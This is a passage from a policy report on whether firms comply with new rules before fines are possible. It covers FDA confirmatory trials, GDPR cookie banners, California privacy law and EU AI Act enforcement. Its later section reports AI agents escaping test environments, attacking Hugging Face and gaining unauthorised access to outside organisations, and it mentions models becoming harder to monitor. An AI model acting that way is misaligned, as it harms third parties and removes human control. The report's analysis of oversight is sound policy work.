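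The count of 35 out of 278 leaves out trials that companies finished late. RAPS reports that Deshmukh, Kesselheim and Rome (2023) looked at approvals from 2012 to 2021 and found that more than half of the confirmatory trials had missed their due dates. HCPLive quotes their explanation that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

Most companies eventually keep these promises. *Trends and Postmarketing Outcomes of Accelerated Approvals* covers 1992 to 2025 and finds that companies had confirmed the benefit for 60 percent of the approvals that required it, and were still running trials for 26 percent. The other 14 percent had ended in withdrawal, including 3 percent where nobody had conducted a trial. The average time to full approval fell from 57 months for the period up to 2014 to about 38 months for the period since. If the later group consists of recent approvals, this overstates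 the improvement, because the group's slowest trials are still running and do not yet count towards the average. Companies with approvals from 2021 to 2025 expect to need about 46 months.

### Good drugs finish first

Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines*, studied 102 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA had moved from accelerated to regular approval. The median wait for full approval was 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of accelerated approval, and 5.6 years when it was not.

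Better drugs also took less time. Drugs that turned out to have a high clinical benefit took a median of 2.3 years, and the rest took 3.9. Drugs first approved with the FDA's most serious safety warning took 4.6 years, compared with 2.9 for those without one. Better drugs may be faster partly because a trial can detect a large benefit sooner than a small one, but companies with weak drugs also have a financial reason to delay.

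Suppose a drug with accelerated approval earns its maker 200 a year. If the confirmatory trial succeeds, the drug will earn 250 a year because insurers will cover it more readily. If the trial fails, the drug will earn nothing. The company gains from an early result only if the chance of success is above 200/250, or 0.8, leaving aside the cost of the trial, which it owes either way. A company that puts the chance at 0.6 expects to earn 150 a year after the trial, so it expects to earn 50 more for each year it delays. If the FDA fines the company 100 for each year the trial is late, delay leaves it with only 100 a year, and it gains by finishing on time if the chance of success is above 0.4. If the FDA would instead stop sales at the deadline, any company whose trial had some chance of success would gain by finishing on time.

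Companies will often be slowest to keep the promises that matter most to patients. Tibau and colleagues suggest that doctors and patients treat a delayed trial as a warning about the drug.

### The 2022 reform

For years the FDA advised companies to start the confirmatory trial before accelerated approval, but the advice was not legally binding. In Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval*, Richard Pazdur, then the agency's leading cancer official, attributed the trouble to companies without adequate funding that wanted to get a "foot in the door" with a small study that had no comparison group.

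In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA the power to require that a trial be under way before approval, or within a set time afterwards. The FDA must now also set the study's conditions before it approves the drug, and it can withdraw an approval more quickly, according to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025). Companies must report their progress every six months. The EU attached similar conditions to its 2023 extension for medical devices, but the FDA can insist on its conditions before the product reaches the market.

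Pink Sheet's *FDORA Effect?* reports that the FDA gave accelerated approval to 11 new drugs in 2023, and that confirmatory trials were under way or complete for all but one, a vaccine for a tropical disease. Many companies were already following the advice before the law. *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* looked at 133 cancer approvals from 1992 to 2022 that had ended in either full approval or withdrawal, and found that the trial had started by the time of accelerated approval in 75 percent of them. The rise from 75 to 91 percent is encouraging, but one more late start in 2023 would have lowered the second figure to 82 percent. The 2023 group also includes drugs for other diseases, for which early starts used to be less common.

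The FDA has since taken a firmer line. In 2025 guidance quoted in Clinical Leader (2026), the agency states that if it requires a trial to be under way and the trial is not, it does not intend to approve the drug until the company has resolved this. In some cases, it may want all the patients recruited first.

It is too early to know whether companies will finish these trials on time. Cancer drugs that earned full approval did so after a median of about three years, so many of the trials for drugs approved in 2023 should be reporting results about now. Even if the law makes late starters begin sooner, they won't necessarily get the shorter wait that Tibau and colleagues found for early starters. Companies that chose to start early may have been better organised or more confident in their drugs, and a company that starts only because it has to may still recruit patients slowly.

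The reform also depends on the FDA's willingness to refuse a drug. In 2025, HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* examined 24 accelerated approvals and found problems with three, all of which the FDA had granted despite concerns from its own reviewers, its outside advisers or both. Two of the drugs are now off the market, and the third's confirmatory trial is behind schedule.

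### What patients gained from early access

If the FDA had made every company finish its trials first, some patients would have died waiting for drugs that worked. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much patients gained from early access. The study covers 90 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. It includes about 179,000 people insured by Medicare, which covers Americans over 65, who got those drugs before the FDA converted the accelerated approval to regular approval or withdrew it.

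Those patients gained about 76,000 years of life by the end of 2022, an average of roughly five months each. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, accounted for 68 percent of the gain. About 45 percent of the patients received a drug that trials eventually showed to prolong life, 48 percent received one that did not, and the rest received one whose effect on survival is unknown. Seventeen percent of all the patients took a drug for a use that the FDA or the manufacturer later withdrew. The model estimates that patients lost survival time in four of the 90 uses.

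Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, which works out to about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American analysts usually consider $100,000 to $150,000 good value. For melanoma drugs, the cost was about $26,000 per year of life gained, well below that range.

These are estimates from a model. Its main version counts a drug without survival data as adding no life, which probably understates the gains. It also leaves out any comfort a drug gave patients. Some patients with advanced cancer will gladly accept an unproven drug, and waiting several years for certainty would not help them.

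Slow trials make early access a worse deal for everyone except the company. Few patients benefit from early access to a drug that works if the company confirms it quickly, but many take a drug that doesn't work if its trial drags on. Among breast cancer drugs, early access lasted an average of 16 months for uses that prolonged life and 36 months for uses that did not. Naci and colleagues also calculated that capping early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, would have cut the cost of each year of life gained by about a third, to $179,000. This suggests that the FDA could be much stricter about deadlines and still keep much of the benefit of early access.

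A company can also complete the trial it promised without establishing whether its drug helps patients live longer. Of the 51 uses that the FDA converted to regular approval, only 25 had evidence that patients lived longer. For the other 26, the agency accepted another indirect measure, such as the time before a tumour grew. Counts of completed trials therefore overstate how much doctors know about these drugs.

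### The duty to publish trial results

Researchers have often failed to publish trial results, even though publishing costs far less than running a trial. American law requires those responsible for many clinical trials to post a summary of the results on ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry, generally within a year of finishing collection of the main data. Congress created this requirement in 2007, but the FDA could not fine anyone for violating it until it issued detailed rules in 2016, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. Those rules took effect in January 2017.

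*Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017, mostly before a fine was possible. Researchers had posted summary results for 46 percent of them and published journal articles about 69 percent. Much of the difference is probably because an article, unlike a registry entry, helps a researcher's career. The law did not apply to all of these trials, so the 46 percent figure does not measure compliance.

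Researchers post results even less often when they have no legal duty to do so. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that by October 2020 the universities had not posted results for about 90 percent of the trials that were due under international good practice. The study counted only four of these trials as covered by American law, though the true number is probably higher because a court ruling that February had extended the law to older trials. The comparison between British and Californian universities is rough, since British researchers may have reported their results elsewhere. But it fits the idea that a legal duty leads to somewhat more reporting even when nobody is fined, though still well short of full compliance.

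### What separates kept promises from broken ones

Timing seems to matter most. Before approval, a company has a strong reason to satisfy the FDA because it wants to sell its drug. After approval, it already has the sales, and the agency has to take the drug away from patients to punish the company. Naci and colleagues note that the FDA has sometimes been slow to act even when a trial failed. The 2022 law moves part of the work to before approval, when the company is most willing to cooperate.

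Someone also has to receive the evidence and be able to evaluate it. Under the March 2020 policy, manufacturers of antibody tests promised to check their own products, and the FDA had no routine way to find out whether they had. A duty to apply by a fixed date lets a regulator catch a careless company when it fails to apply or when it submits poor data. Reviewing applications takes staff, and the FDA's average review time for COVID-19 tests rose from 3 days in March 2020 to 65 days by December 2021, although it had tripled the number of people working on them.

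Some companies intend to keep their promises but don't know how. HHS OIG surveyed 237 developers of COVID-19 tests and found that only 28 percent had ever been through any kind of FDA approval. Of the 22 with experience of both ordinary and emergency reviews, 20 received authorisation for the first test they submitted, compared with 40 percent of those with no experience. Clear instructions helped, and most developers who used the FDA's application templates liked them. But the agency revised one template six times by the end of May 2020, and some developers had to repeat their experiments because the requirements changed while they waited.

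For AI labs, the equivalent promise would be to release a model now and complete or publish its safety tests later. Labs would probably be most willing to keep that promise for tests they expect to pass. Deadlines suited to drugs would also be far too long for AI models. A cancer drug may stay on sale for decades, so a confirmatory trial that takes three years still helps most of the patients who will ever take it. A lab may replace a model within months, so a test report published a year after launch would describe a product that few people still use. If a regulator does accept late evidence from labs, it could require the tests to be running at launch, as the FDA now can with drug trials, and restrict the next model until the results for the last one are in.

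## Do companies comply before anyone can fine them?

A drug company that owes the FDA a trial has made a specific promise, and the regulator is waiting for the result. Most firms facing a new rule have made no such promise, and the regulator may never check on them. Outsiders usually can't watch these firms prepare, but they can observe websites, because anyone with suitable software can load a page and record which companies receive the visitor's data. When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation began to apply in 2018, many sites made changes, mostly at the last minute. Changes that were visible to visitors lasted better than hidden ones.

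### The week the GDPR began to apply

The EU adopted its main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in April 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. The law requires firms to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. Regulators can fine firms that break it up to €20 million or 4 percent of their worldwide annual revenue, whichever is larger. Many website owners had reason to worry about fines because their sites load code from outside vendors that place adverts, count visitors or host videos. Many of these vendors use cookies, small files stored in the browser, to recognise people from one site to the next.

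Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, followed 27,303 popular websites, loading each home page as if from France once just before the GDPR applied and 13 times over the next six months. The average site used 14.5 vendors beforehand and about 15 percent fewer a week after the law applied. Three-quarters of that drop came within a couple of days of the deadline.

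Two years of notice therefore seem to have produced little early change. Other data suggest that vendor use was steady or rising in the months before the deadline. Sites may still have been acting in good faith, since they could drop a vendor by deleting a few lines of code and had no reason to give up the revenue sooner. A firm whose preparations take months has to start earlier.

By the end of 2018 the average site used as many vendors as it had before the law took effect. Advertising vendors, which regulators had criticised most, lost 24 percent of their places on websites in the first week and were still 6 percent down in December. Only a third of the links that sites cut in the first week had returned by December, and most of the recovery came from sites taking on vendors they had not used before. Vendor use had also been growing by about 6 percent a year, which would explain about a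 fifth of the recovery. The recovery therefore doesn't show that sites relaxed once they saw that no fines were coming. The law covers any site that targets people in the EU, so Johnson and colleagues had no good comparison group, and their figures for December are less reliable than those for the first week.

### Did websites expect fines?

Regulators issued few fines of any kind under the GDPR in 2018, and none to websites for their use of vendors. The first penalties for cookies came in December 2020, when France fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million. That year, 21 of 30 national data protection authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technical resources they needed.

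Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have added vendors because they stopped expecting fines, but they call this speculation. They had no direct measure of what sites expected, so as rough substitutes they used how often people in each country searched Google for the GDPR and how strict businesses had rated each country's regulator in a 2008 survey. Sites used fewer vendors when searches were high, and this link was weaker where the regulator had a strict reputation. Perhaps sites believed lax regulators would act only while the public was paying attention. But searches also peaked around the date the law began to apply, so they may simply reflect the deadline.

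A better clue is that the 4 percent cap applies to worldwide revenue, however little of it comes from Europe. Suppose two sites each earn 100 a year, one of them 5 from European visitors and the other 95. Ignoring the €20 million alternative, each risks a fine of up to 4, which is most of the first site's European revenue but very little of the second's. The first site therefore has much more reason to stop tracking Europeans. In the first week, sites with a small share of European visitors did cut about twice as many vendors as sites with a large share. Many sites apparently weighed a possible fine against what tracking earned them, even though no regulator had yet fined a site like theirs.

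### What lay behind the cookie banners

Many websites added cookie banners, which ask visitors to accept tracking. *We Value Your Privacy ... Now Take Some Cookies* (2018) found banners on 62.1 percent of 6,759 popular sites across the EU after the law applied, up from 46.1 percent in January 2018.

Most of the consent banners did not do what the law required. *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) reports a check of 680 leading British sites that used one of the five most common banner suppliers. The check was made in September 2019, sixteen months after the GDPR began to apply, and set three minimum conditions: visitors had to consent by a clear action, rejecting everything had to take no more clicks than accepting it, and no optional box could start out ticked. Only 11.8 percent of the sites met all three. Half had no button for rejecting everything, and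 about a third counted actions such as scrolling down the page, or just visiting it, as consent.

Sites had a financial reason to design banners this way. In an experiment, Nouwens and colleagues added consent pop-ups to the pages that 40 people visited in their ordinary browsing. Removing the reject button from the first screen raised the chance of consent by 22 to 23 percentage points. Adding a banner costs a site very little, but making refusal easy could therefore cost it much of its income from targeted advertising.

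Some sites also ignored visitors' cookie choices. *Do Cookie Banners Respect my Choice?* (Matte, Bielova and Santos, 2019) compared what visitors clicked with the consent the banner stored and passed to advertisers. Of 1,426 European sites, 141 recorded consent before the visitor had chosen anything. Closer tests of 560 sites found at least one suspected violation on 54 percent of them. On 27 of the 560, the banner recorded full consent after the visitor had explicitly refused.

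That last figure is only 5 percent, so sites ignored a refusal outright much less often than they made refusing difficult. Matte and colleagues could detect ignored refusals only because the advertising industry had published the format in which these banners store consent. A site could also record a refusal correctly and still let vendors track the visitor by other means.

### France's six-month grace period

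On 1 October 2020 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, published final rules requiring sites to make refusing cookies as easy as accepting them, and gave sites a grace period until the end of March 2021 to comply. Hunton Privacy Blog's *CNIL Calls Organizations to Audit Their Sites and Apps for Cookie Compliance* (2021) reports that the CNIL wrote to about 300 organisations in February to remind them.

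The CNIL began its investigations in April, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. In May it ordered about 20 organisations to comply within a month or face fines of up to 2 percent of their turnover. The CNIL's *Cookies equally easily accepted or refused* (2021) reports that those organisations corrected their practices, and that in July it sent orders to 40 more. The law firm Cooley counts about 30 further orders that December.

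The deadline seems to have had little effect on sites that received no order. In *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026) used archived web pages to track cookie banners between 2018 and 2024. They found no clear rise in reject buttons on French sites when the grace period ended. The rise came after 31 December 2021, when the CNIL fined Google €150 million and Meta €60 million for making cookies harder to refuse than to accept. They counted 16 percent more compliant French sites in March 2022, and a further 22 percent by September.

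In December 2020, during the grace period, Google received a much-publicised fine for placing cookies without prior consent. The later fines concerned the reject button itself, so other sites could see exactly what the regulator objected to and how much it might fine them. This fits the idea that firms respond to the first relevant penalty as well as to the date when penalties become possible.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. Just 81 of the French sites showed a banner throughout the study. Reject buttons also became more common across Europe in 2022, and the privacy campaign group noyb was filing complaints about the same problem. Google announced a new banner that April, which other companies may have copied. One of the study's authors works at the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines work, but not that its grace period achieved little.

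There is also some evidence that the deadline mattered. Johnson and colleagues kept scanning their international sample and found that the average number of vendors fell by just under 4 percent in the four weeks around the deadline, about a quarter of the fall in 2018. Most of the drop came in a single week. Many of these sites answered to regulators in other countries, which may have diluted the effect.

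Among the 2,479 sites across Europe that always had a cookie banner, the share offering a way to refuse cookies rose from 3 percent in 2018 to 31 percent in 2024. These figures are approximate because the archives preserved only about half of all banners. Dimova and colleagues compared 23 countries and found that compliance was higher where the regulator had brought more cookie cases (a correlation of 0.42). Compliance was more closely linked to whether the regulator had published guidance (0.62). Denmark had the best record, with 61 percent of sites offering a way to refuse by 2024, although the study lists no cookie fines there.

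Guidance may help because some firms want to comply and don't know how. But countries that care more about privacy probably publish more guidance and also have more careful companies, so the correlation could arise even if the guidance had no effect. Firms also respond when someone contacts them directly. noyb complained about 500 websites in May 2021, and 42 percent of them had fixed the problem by August, even though noyb cannot fine anyone.

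The companies that supply ready-made banners did less. Regulators usually act against the website, and most suppliers still let their customers use banners without a reject button. In 2024, 55 percent of sites using the supplier Cookiebot offered a way to refuse, compared with 13 percent of those using Cookies Consent.

### Some developers leave instead

A firm can also respond to a new rule by withdrawing its product or never launching it. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It concludes that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and cut the number of new ones by 47 percent.

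In their model, launches should fall before the law applies, because a developer who expects a costly law has less reason to start building a new app. Closures should come later, because the owner of an existing app has already paid to develop it and can keep earning from it until the law applies. Launches did begin to fall well before May 2018.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) dispute the estimate of how many apps closed because of the GDPR. Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps at the time, and the number in its store fell by more than 116,000 in one day in March 2018, almost two months before the law applied. There was no similar drop in Apple's store, which had always removed old apps. Google, rather than the developers, may have withdrawn many of the apps whose closure Janßen and colleagues attribute to the GDPR.

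The objection is weaker against the fall in launches, because launches halved on Apple's store as well as Google's. But the decline on both stores began around the middle of 2017, and a maturing app market could explain part of it. Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers in 2019. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the law's requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had developed. The survey missed developers who had already left the business, so the true shares may be higher.

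A developer who withdraws an app because it cannot protect users' data may be doing what legislators wanted. The loss is greater when the app would have been harmless and its developer could not afford legal advice. In the survey, 36 percent of developers complained that they did not know the regulation's details, which suggests that some of the closures and cancelled launches were avoidable. Larger companies had an easier time. When websites that used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's dropped one in the first week, they kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

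### California's 30 days to fix a breach

California's privacy law applied from 1 January 2020, but the state's attorney general could not enforce it until 1 July. A business that sold personal information had to put a link on its home page that let people opt out of the sale. If the attorney general found a violation, the business had 30 days to fix it without penalty.

In July 2021, after a year of enforcement, the attorney general reported that 75 percent of the businesses that had received a notice had fixed the breach within 30 days. The rest were still within their 30 days or under investigation. By this measure the cure period worked very well.

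Compliance looked worse in an outside test. In 2020 Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that tests products, asked 543 Californians to opt out at 214 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information. Three volunteers tried each broker. For 42.5 percent of the brokers, at least one of the three could not find an opt-out link. Staff then checked the sites where all three had failed and confirmed that at least 24 companies had no link on their home page. Volunteers who found a way to opt out often had trouble too. A burdensome or broken process stopped them in about 14 percent of attempts, and in about 46 percent they were left waiting or unsure whether the request had worked.

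These findings and the attorney general's can both be true because they describe different businesses. Suppose that 200 companies lack the link. The attorney general writes to 40 of them, and 30 add it. The success rate after notice is 75 percent, but 170 companies still have no link. The attorney general counted only firms that knew an official was watching them, whereas Consumer Reports tested brokers whether or not they had received a notice, and did so in the law's first year, before most notices had gone out. A business could also satisfy the attorney general by adding a link that a volunteer would still struggle to use.

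A guaranteed cure period also gives businesses a reason to wait. The firm in the five-regime example has a 0.4 chance of getting caught, and its programme costs 30. If it put off the programme until it received a notice, it would expect to pay only 0.4 × 30 = 12, and it would never have to pay the fine, however high. A high rate of cures is therefore what we would expect if many businesses were ignoring the law until they received a notice.

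Businesses that took the warning seriously still had to identify what they were doing wrong. In August 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million in the first public settlement under the law. Sephora said on its website that it did not sell customers' information. The attorney general alleged that it let other companies track customers in return for advertising and analytics, which the law treats as a sale, and that it ignored a browser setting people use to opt out of such sales. Sephora had received a notice but did not fix the violations within the 30 days allowed.

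Californian voters had already approved changes that ended the guaranteed cure period from January 2023 and created a second enforcer, the California Privacy Protection Agency. Officials can still give a business time to fix a breach, but they no longer have to. Many of the cases since then have involved opt-outs that did not work properly. In 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million after the attorney general alleged that it kept sharing data with advertisers about readers who had opted out. The agency fined the clothing company Todd Snyder about $345,000, partly because its opt-out tool had been broken for 40 days. It did not accept that the company could leave compliance to its privacy software supplier. In February 2026 Disney agreed to pay $2.75 million over claims that a viewer's opt-out often applied only to the device or streaming service on which they had made it.

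These cases show that some large companies still had faulty systems behind working links years after the law took effect. They do not show whether businesses comply earlier now that they can't rely on a cure period. Officials choose which cases to bring, and the rules grew stricter in 2023, so simply comparing the years before and after the cure period ended would be misleading.

### Compliance that outsiders can see

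Privacy rules require two kinds of work from firms. *Visible compliance* is work that a customer or an official can check at a glance, such as a banner, an opt-out link or a privacy policy. *Hidden compliance* is work in the firm's own systems and its dealings with suppliers, such as stopping the flow of data when someone refuses to share it. Hidden compliance often costs more, since the firm may have to give up revenue or rebuild its software.

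Before anyone can fine them, firms have more reason to do visible compliance work than hidden work. Visible work reassures customers and business partners, and a firm that skips it is easy to catch. Regulators strengthen this tendency when they start with what they can see. In MLex's 2021 article *Website owners face cookie-banner fines in France by year's end*, a CNIL official described the regulator's approach as clarifying the rules, then making sites conform, and only then checking "whether the choices users make are respected". That order is sensible for a small staff, but it meant the hidden work was checked last.

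In September 2025 the CNIL fined the fashion retailer SHEIN €150 million. CMSWire's *The New Customer Data Privacy Risk* lists among the violations tracking that continued after customers had refused it. Two months later the CNIL fined the publisher Condé Nast €750,000 for placing cookies on a French site before visitors had validly consented. It had ordered the same publisher to comply in 2021 and closed the case in 2022, so a firm that satisfies a regulator once may not stay compliant.

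Hidden work can become visible. Most visitors cannot see which vendors a website uses, but Johnson and colleagues could count them with free software. Once researchers can measure a practice cheaply, campaigners can complain about it and regulators can choose whom to investigate.

Some AI safety work is visible in the same way. Anyone can read a lab's published safety framework, or ask a released model for help with something dangerous and see whether it refuses. Labs have good reason to do this work early, because a journalist or a customer can embarrass them if they don't.

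Outsiders can't see most of the expensive work. A lab has to search for dangerous abilities before release, protect its models from theft, monitor the ones its own staff already use, and sometimes hold back a profitable product. Outsiders see a report on some of this, but a short test and a thorough one can produce similar reports. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary code that providers of general-purpose AI models can use to show they comply with the AI Act. It has the same problem to the extent that officials rely on documents the labs write themselves.

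Labs get more scrutiny than most websites, including from their own employees, some of whom would object loudly if the company faked its safety tests. But nobody outside a lab can tell that it skipped a test on an unreleased model, whereas a researcher with a laptop can find out that a website ignores refusals. If officials start with what is easiest to check, as the CNIL did, labs could spend a grace period improving their documents and leave the more expensive work until someone can inspect it.

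## What have labs done while new AI laws were lightly enforced?

The EU gave AI labs a year in which its rules applied but it could not fine anyone for breaking them. California's law has allowed fines since it took effect in January 2026, but the state has not announced any. Under both, labs produced new safety documents, and some left out information they were supposed to publish. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' computer systems. Officials became much more forceful after that, so it is hard to tell how labs would have behaved if the laws had been the main pressure on them.

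### What labs owed the EU in the first year

From 2 August 2025, companies providing general-purpose AI models in the EU had to document them for officials and for businesses building on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train them. Companies with models already on the market got extra time. Providers of the most advanced models also had to notify the European Commission once they knew they were developing one, and to assess and reduce the risk that it would cause large-scale harm. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of such harm, including chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, and loss of control, in which an AI acts outside human direction.

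Most of the leading labs chose to meet these duties through the Code of Practice, which has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta did not sign. Both have the same legal duties as the other labs but must show compliance another way.

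In its guidelines, the Commission promises to trust labs more if they sign the Code, and warns other companies to expect more questions and to answer them in more detail, according to *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026). This benefit was small in the first year, when the Commission could not force anyone to answer. A lab that signed in 2025 was probably either confident that it already did most of what the Code requires or thinking ahead to August 2026, when the Commission could start forcing companies to answer. The most careful labs had the least to lose by signing, so it is hard to measure the Code's effect by comparing signatories with Meta, which did not sign.

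During the year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which labs gave it information and discussed with officials how to assess and reduce their models' risks. The European Commission called these talks "a first tool of choice" and said the AI Office would continue them after August 2026, if anything more intensively. In Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, a lawyer whose firm represents providers recalls the approach as "very cooperative".

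Talks like these are useful while nobody has settled what adequate testing involves. Officials can learn how a lab tests its models, and the lab can learn what the officials think is missing, before either side takes a legal position. But the talks were private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any lab changed its tests because of them. The labs also knew when the same officials could start fining them, so a lab with a weakness to hide may have said less as that date approached.

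### The summaries that labs did not publish

The training-data summary is the easiest of these duties for an outsider to check, because a lab either publishes it or does not. Many labs published only a sketchy summary or none, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Websites facing the GDPR, by contrast, did their most visible work first. Some AI developers also failed to answer the Commission's informal questions about copyright.

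Cost probably explains the difference. A cookie banner costs a site little, but a detailed list of training sources could help authors and publishers sue a lab and show rivals where it gets its data. xAI and Meta both declined to sign the Code's copyright chapter, which fits this explanation. Visibility alone therefore did not lead labs to comply early when compliance could be expensive.

Labs were more willing to publish safety frameworks, but these are only plans. The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tracks changes to labs' safety policies and breaches of them. Its *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* argues that labs tend not to keep commitments that conflict with releasing a model. The group looks for failures, so its collection cannot show how often labs keep their commitments.

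Officials also mostly see what labs report about themselves. In November 2026, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties in the EU AI Act depend on labs' own declarations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that they want the EU to be able to check labs' claims about test results and computing power.

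### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had left a test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic reported that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

The fullest public account of the OpenAI incident comes from a lawsuit that California filed in November. The Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents, and that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face told the company days later. The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

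No court has tested these allegations yet, and the figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret because they may differ greatly in seriousness and a lab that watches its tests closely will count more of them. However, a lab that invests in safety in good faith should find its own failures and stop them from recurring. If California is right that an outsider found this one and that there were many others, OpenAI had not done enough to find and prevent its failures.

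The Hugging Face attack came about eleven months after the EU's duty to reduce such risks began to apply. People disagree about whether the duty covered the tests. The AI Act exempts research, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes lawyers who say this exemption puts testing outside the Act. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

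The Commission's argument is reasonable. Labs must notify it about advanced models still in development, so legislators evidently did not mean officials to ignore a model until its launch. One of the two OpenAI models involved also appears to have been public already. But if the lawyers are right, a lab could have met every duty under the Act and still run the same dangerous tests. The incidents would then show a gap in the law's coverage, and little about how labs used the grace period.

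### The first formal requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler writes that the office expected providers to use the preceding period to work out which of their models the law covers, draft the documentation, appoint a representative, and either sign the Code or comply with its three chapters another way.

Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing those models, how much access they give outside testers, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including those that had not published a training summary or had ignored informal questions.

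Virkkunen did not name the companies. She said some providers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. This gives labs a reason to cooperate informally, since it may spare them a formal request. It also means the public knows least about the labs in closest contact with officials.

A company has to answer a formal request, unlike a dialogue. If it does not, or if its answer is incomplete or misleading, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same limit applies to a breach of the main duties. Three percent of annual turnover is about eleven days of sales, so most expensive tests are worth running if a lab thinks a fine is at all likely.

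The office has few people for enforcement. Soares reports that it had 145 staff when its powers began, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. The copyright questions alone went to about as many companies as the compliance team has members. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the November letter, has recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

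Outside help could make up for some of this. A panel of 60 independent experts advises the office, and a new reporting tool lets people who work with AI providers report violations securely. The tool may be especially useful for work outsiders cannot see, because an employee is often the only person who could notice that a lab skipped a test.

The Commission's tone became tougher over the autumn. Asked about the incidents on 11 September, spokesman Thomas Regnier said that labs should "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could withdraw or recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over particular incidents before.

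In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had voluntarily handed over documents. Constantin recounts that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission was asking the two labs how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the labs had changed their safety practices since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

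By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings. Stanciuc quotes a spokesperson saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Bloomberg's sources expected it to open proceedings against both labs in December or January.

### Dialogue or early enforcement?

Shortly before the Commission gained its powers, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations urged it to use them "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably influence how companies behaved for years. Touzet wanted the Commission to concentrate its small staff on the few labs with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident before looking at a risk.

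A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue". The office has good reasons to prefer dialogue to fines. If it fined a lab over a test that experts later decided was adequate, it would lose credibility with every lab, and a lab that expects a fine may stop volunteering information. Fining American companies also carries political risk. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation.

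The bank models support Touzet's point about credibility, since a supervisor that banks doubt ends up with more cases than it can handle. A few early actions could persuade labs to comply while the AI Office can still pursue those that do not. But the bank models assume that the supervisor knows what counts as compliance, and the AI Office is still working that out.

The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because the Commission can use its powers without fining anyone. Christoph describes how it did this under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It opened formal proceedings against X within months of the duties taking effect in August 2023 and later pursued several other platforms. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made other platforms take the law more seriously. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI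 and Anthropic this winter, it will have moved about as quickly as it did under the Digital Services Act.

If, during a private structured dialogue, a lab offers a specific measure to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can also make the offer legally binding and close the matter. This could suit AI well, because the lab proposes a measure it knows is feasible and then cannot drop it when a rival releases a new model.

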